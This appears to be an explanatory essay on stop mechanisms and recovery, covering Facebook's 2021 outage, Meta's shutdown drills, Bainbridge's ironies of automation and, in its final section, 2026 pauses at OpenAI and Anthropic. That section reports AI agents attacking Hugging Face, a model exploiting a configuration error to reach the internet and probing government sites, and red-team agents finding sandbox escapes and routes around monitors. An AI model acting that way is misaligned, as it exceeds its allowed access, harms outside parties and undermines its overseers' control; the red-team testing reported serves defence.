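On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline for almost six hours (ThousandEyes, *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*). According to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. Facebook had an automated check for dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from blocking this one.

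A fallback then extended the failure. Facebook's smaller sites ran the servers that the rest of the internet used to find its services. If one of these servers lost contact with the data centres, it stopped advertising its own address, since the likely cause was a bad connection at that site. This works well when one site fails, because traffic can go elsewhere. But with the whole backbone down, every site withdrew at once, and nobody outside could find the servers, although they were still running. From outside, the outage first looked like a failure of internet names, as Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes, though the cause was deeper in the network.

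The outage also kept Facebook's engineers from reaching the data centres over the normal network, and it disabled many of their tools for investigating outages, which depended on the same internet names. The company's separate network for emergency access, called an out-of-band network, was down too. Engineers then had to travel to the data centres, pass through strict physical security and work on equipment designed to be hard to tamper with.

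The normal and emergency connections failed together, which is the kind of failure the beta-factor model describes, so the second one added no protection. A recovery channel needs its own cables, power, login system and list of addresses, and somebody has to check that none of them depends on the main network. For the delivery fleet, that could mean a separate radio frequency for stop orders, a physical button on every robot and a printed list of phone numbers.

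Each channel also gives attackers another way in. In its account, Facebook defends the security that slowed the repair, arguing that better protection every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That trade-off would be less attractive if the network controlled robots that could injure someone while engineers waited for access.

Meta (formerly Facebook) later found that a stop signal can disable the system that sends it. Meta's *Lights out, systems on* (2026) describes preparations for a sudden loss of power across a region of data centres. During shutdown, the signal also stopped parts of the control plane that were supposed to pass it on, so some services never received it and kept running unmanaged. Meta responded by letting the control plane ignore power-related shutdown signals. A company that copied this for an emergency stop would need another way to shut down a control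 plane that was causing harm.

Restarting a network raises a similar problem. If program A needs B to start and B needs A, neither can start after a full shutdown, even if they have run together for years. Meta tests new software for these circular dependencies and keeps a recovery kit that can start the essential programs if the tests miss a dependency.

### Skills that people lose

Separate channels help only if someone knows how to use them. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to handle the hardest moments but takes away the practice that would prepare them. In the studies she cites, experienced plant operators changed a process with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. She concluded that a skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Yet that operator has to take over when something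 is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once worked manually, and that their successors would never have run a plant by hand.

Better automation gives supervisors even less practice at taking control. Suppose each supervisor in the delivery fleet drives a robot by remote control once in 100 shifts. At 250 shifts a year, she gets two or three chances a year to practise. If improved software reduces the need to once in 5,000 shifts, she gets one chance in 20 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

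Her paper draws mainly on industrial plants of the 1970s and early 1980s. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to look for the same problems in later technology. A 2014 study supports part of her argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

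A 2025 study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. Ten minutes of manual remote control would take about 2% of a supervisor's eight-hour shift. A simulator can present only the faults its designers thought of, so she argued that training should teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.

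### Drills and staged restarts

Restarting equipment also takes practice. For years, Facebook had run "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, but the drills helped its engineers restore service when that happened. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring all the traffic at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers increased the load gradually, so services came back without another general failure.

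A drill can cause the accident it is meant to prepare for, so Meta introduced its newer exercises in stages. In these exercises, Meta cuts the power to a region without any preparation just beforehand, to imitate a real failure. A region is typically 50 to 60 times the size of the units that Meta had tested before. Its engineers first looked for problems in regions that were not yet in service and in replicas of working ones. They then cut the power to the newest and smallest working regions, and later to large ones. Meta had decided in advance that brief errors were acceptable, but that lost data and lasting effects on other regions were not. Most of these tests covered storage and databases rather than regions serving live users, so they do not yet show that users would hardly notice a lost region.

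Knight had also practised disaster recovery with test data over a weekend in October 2011. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, ten months before its far larger loss. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of test data to its recovery list, but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

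### Pauses at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI paused work more than once after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

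A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again in future. Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

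Before restarting frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed these. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, though harder routes may exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in a separate review but had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them.

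Anthropic's pause was still in force at the end of November. The company had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January and suspended general releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a precaution, not a response to an incident. Postponing work that has not begun is much easier than stopping agents that are already running, so the delay does not show whether Anthropic could stop them quickly.

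According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop the next one, which gives staff time to find a fault before it can affect a successor. Amodei had recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.
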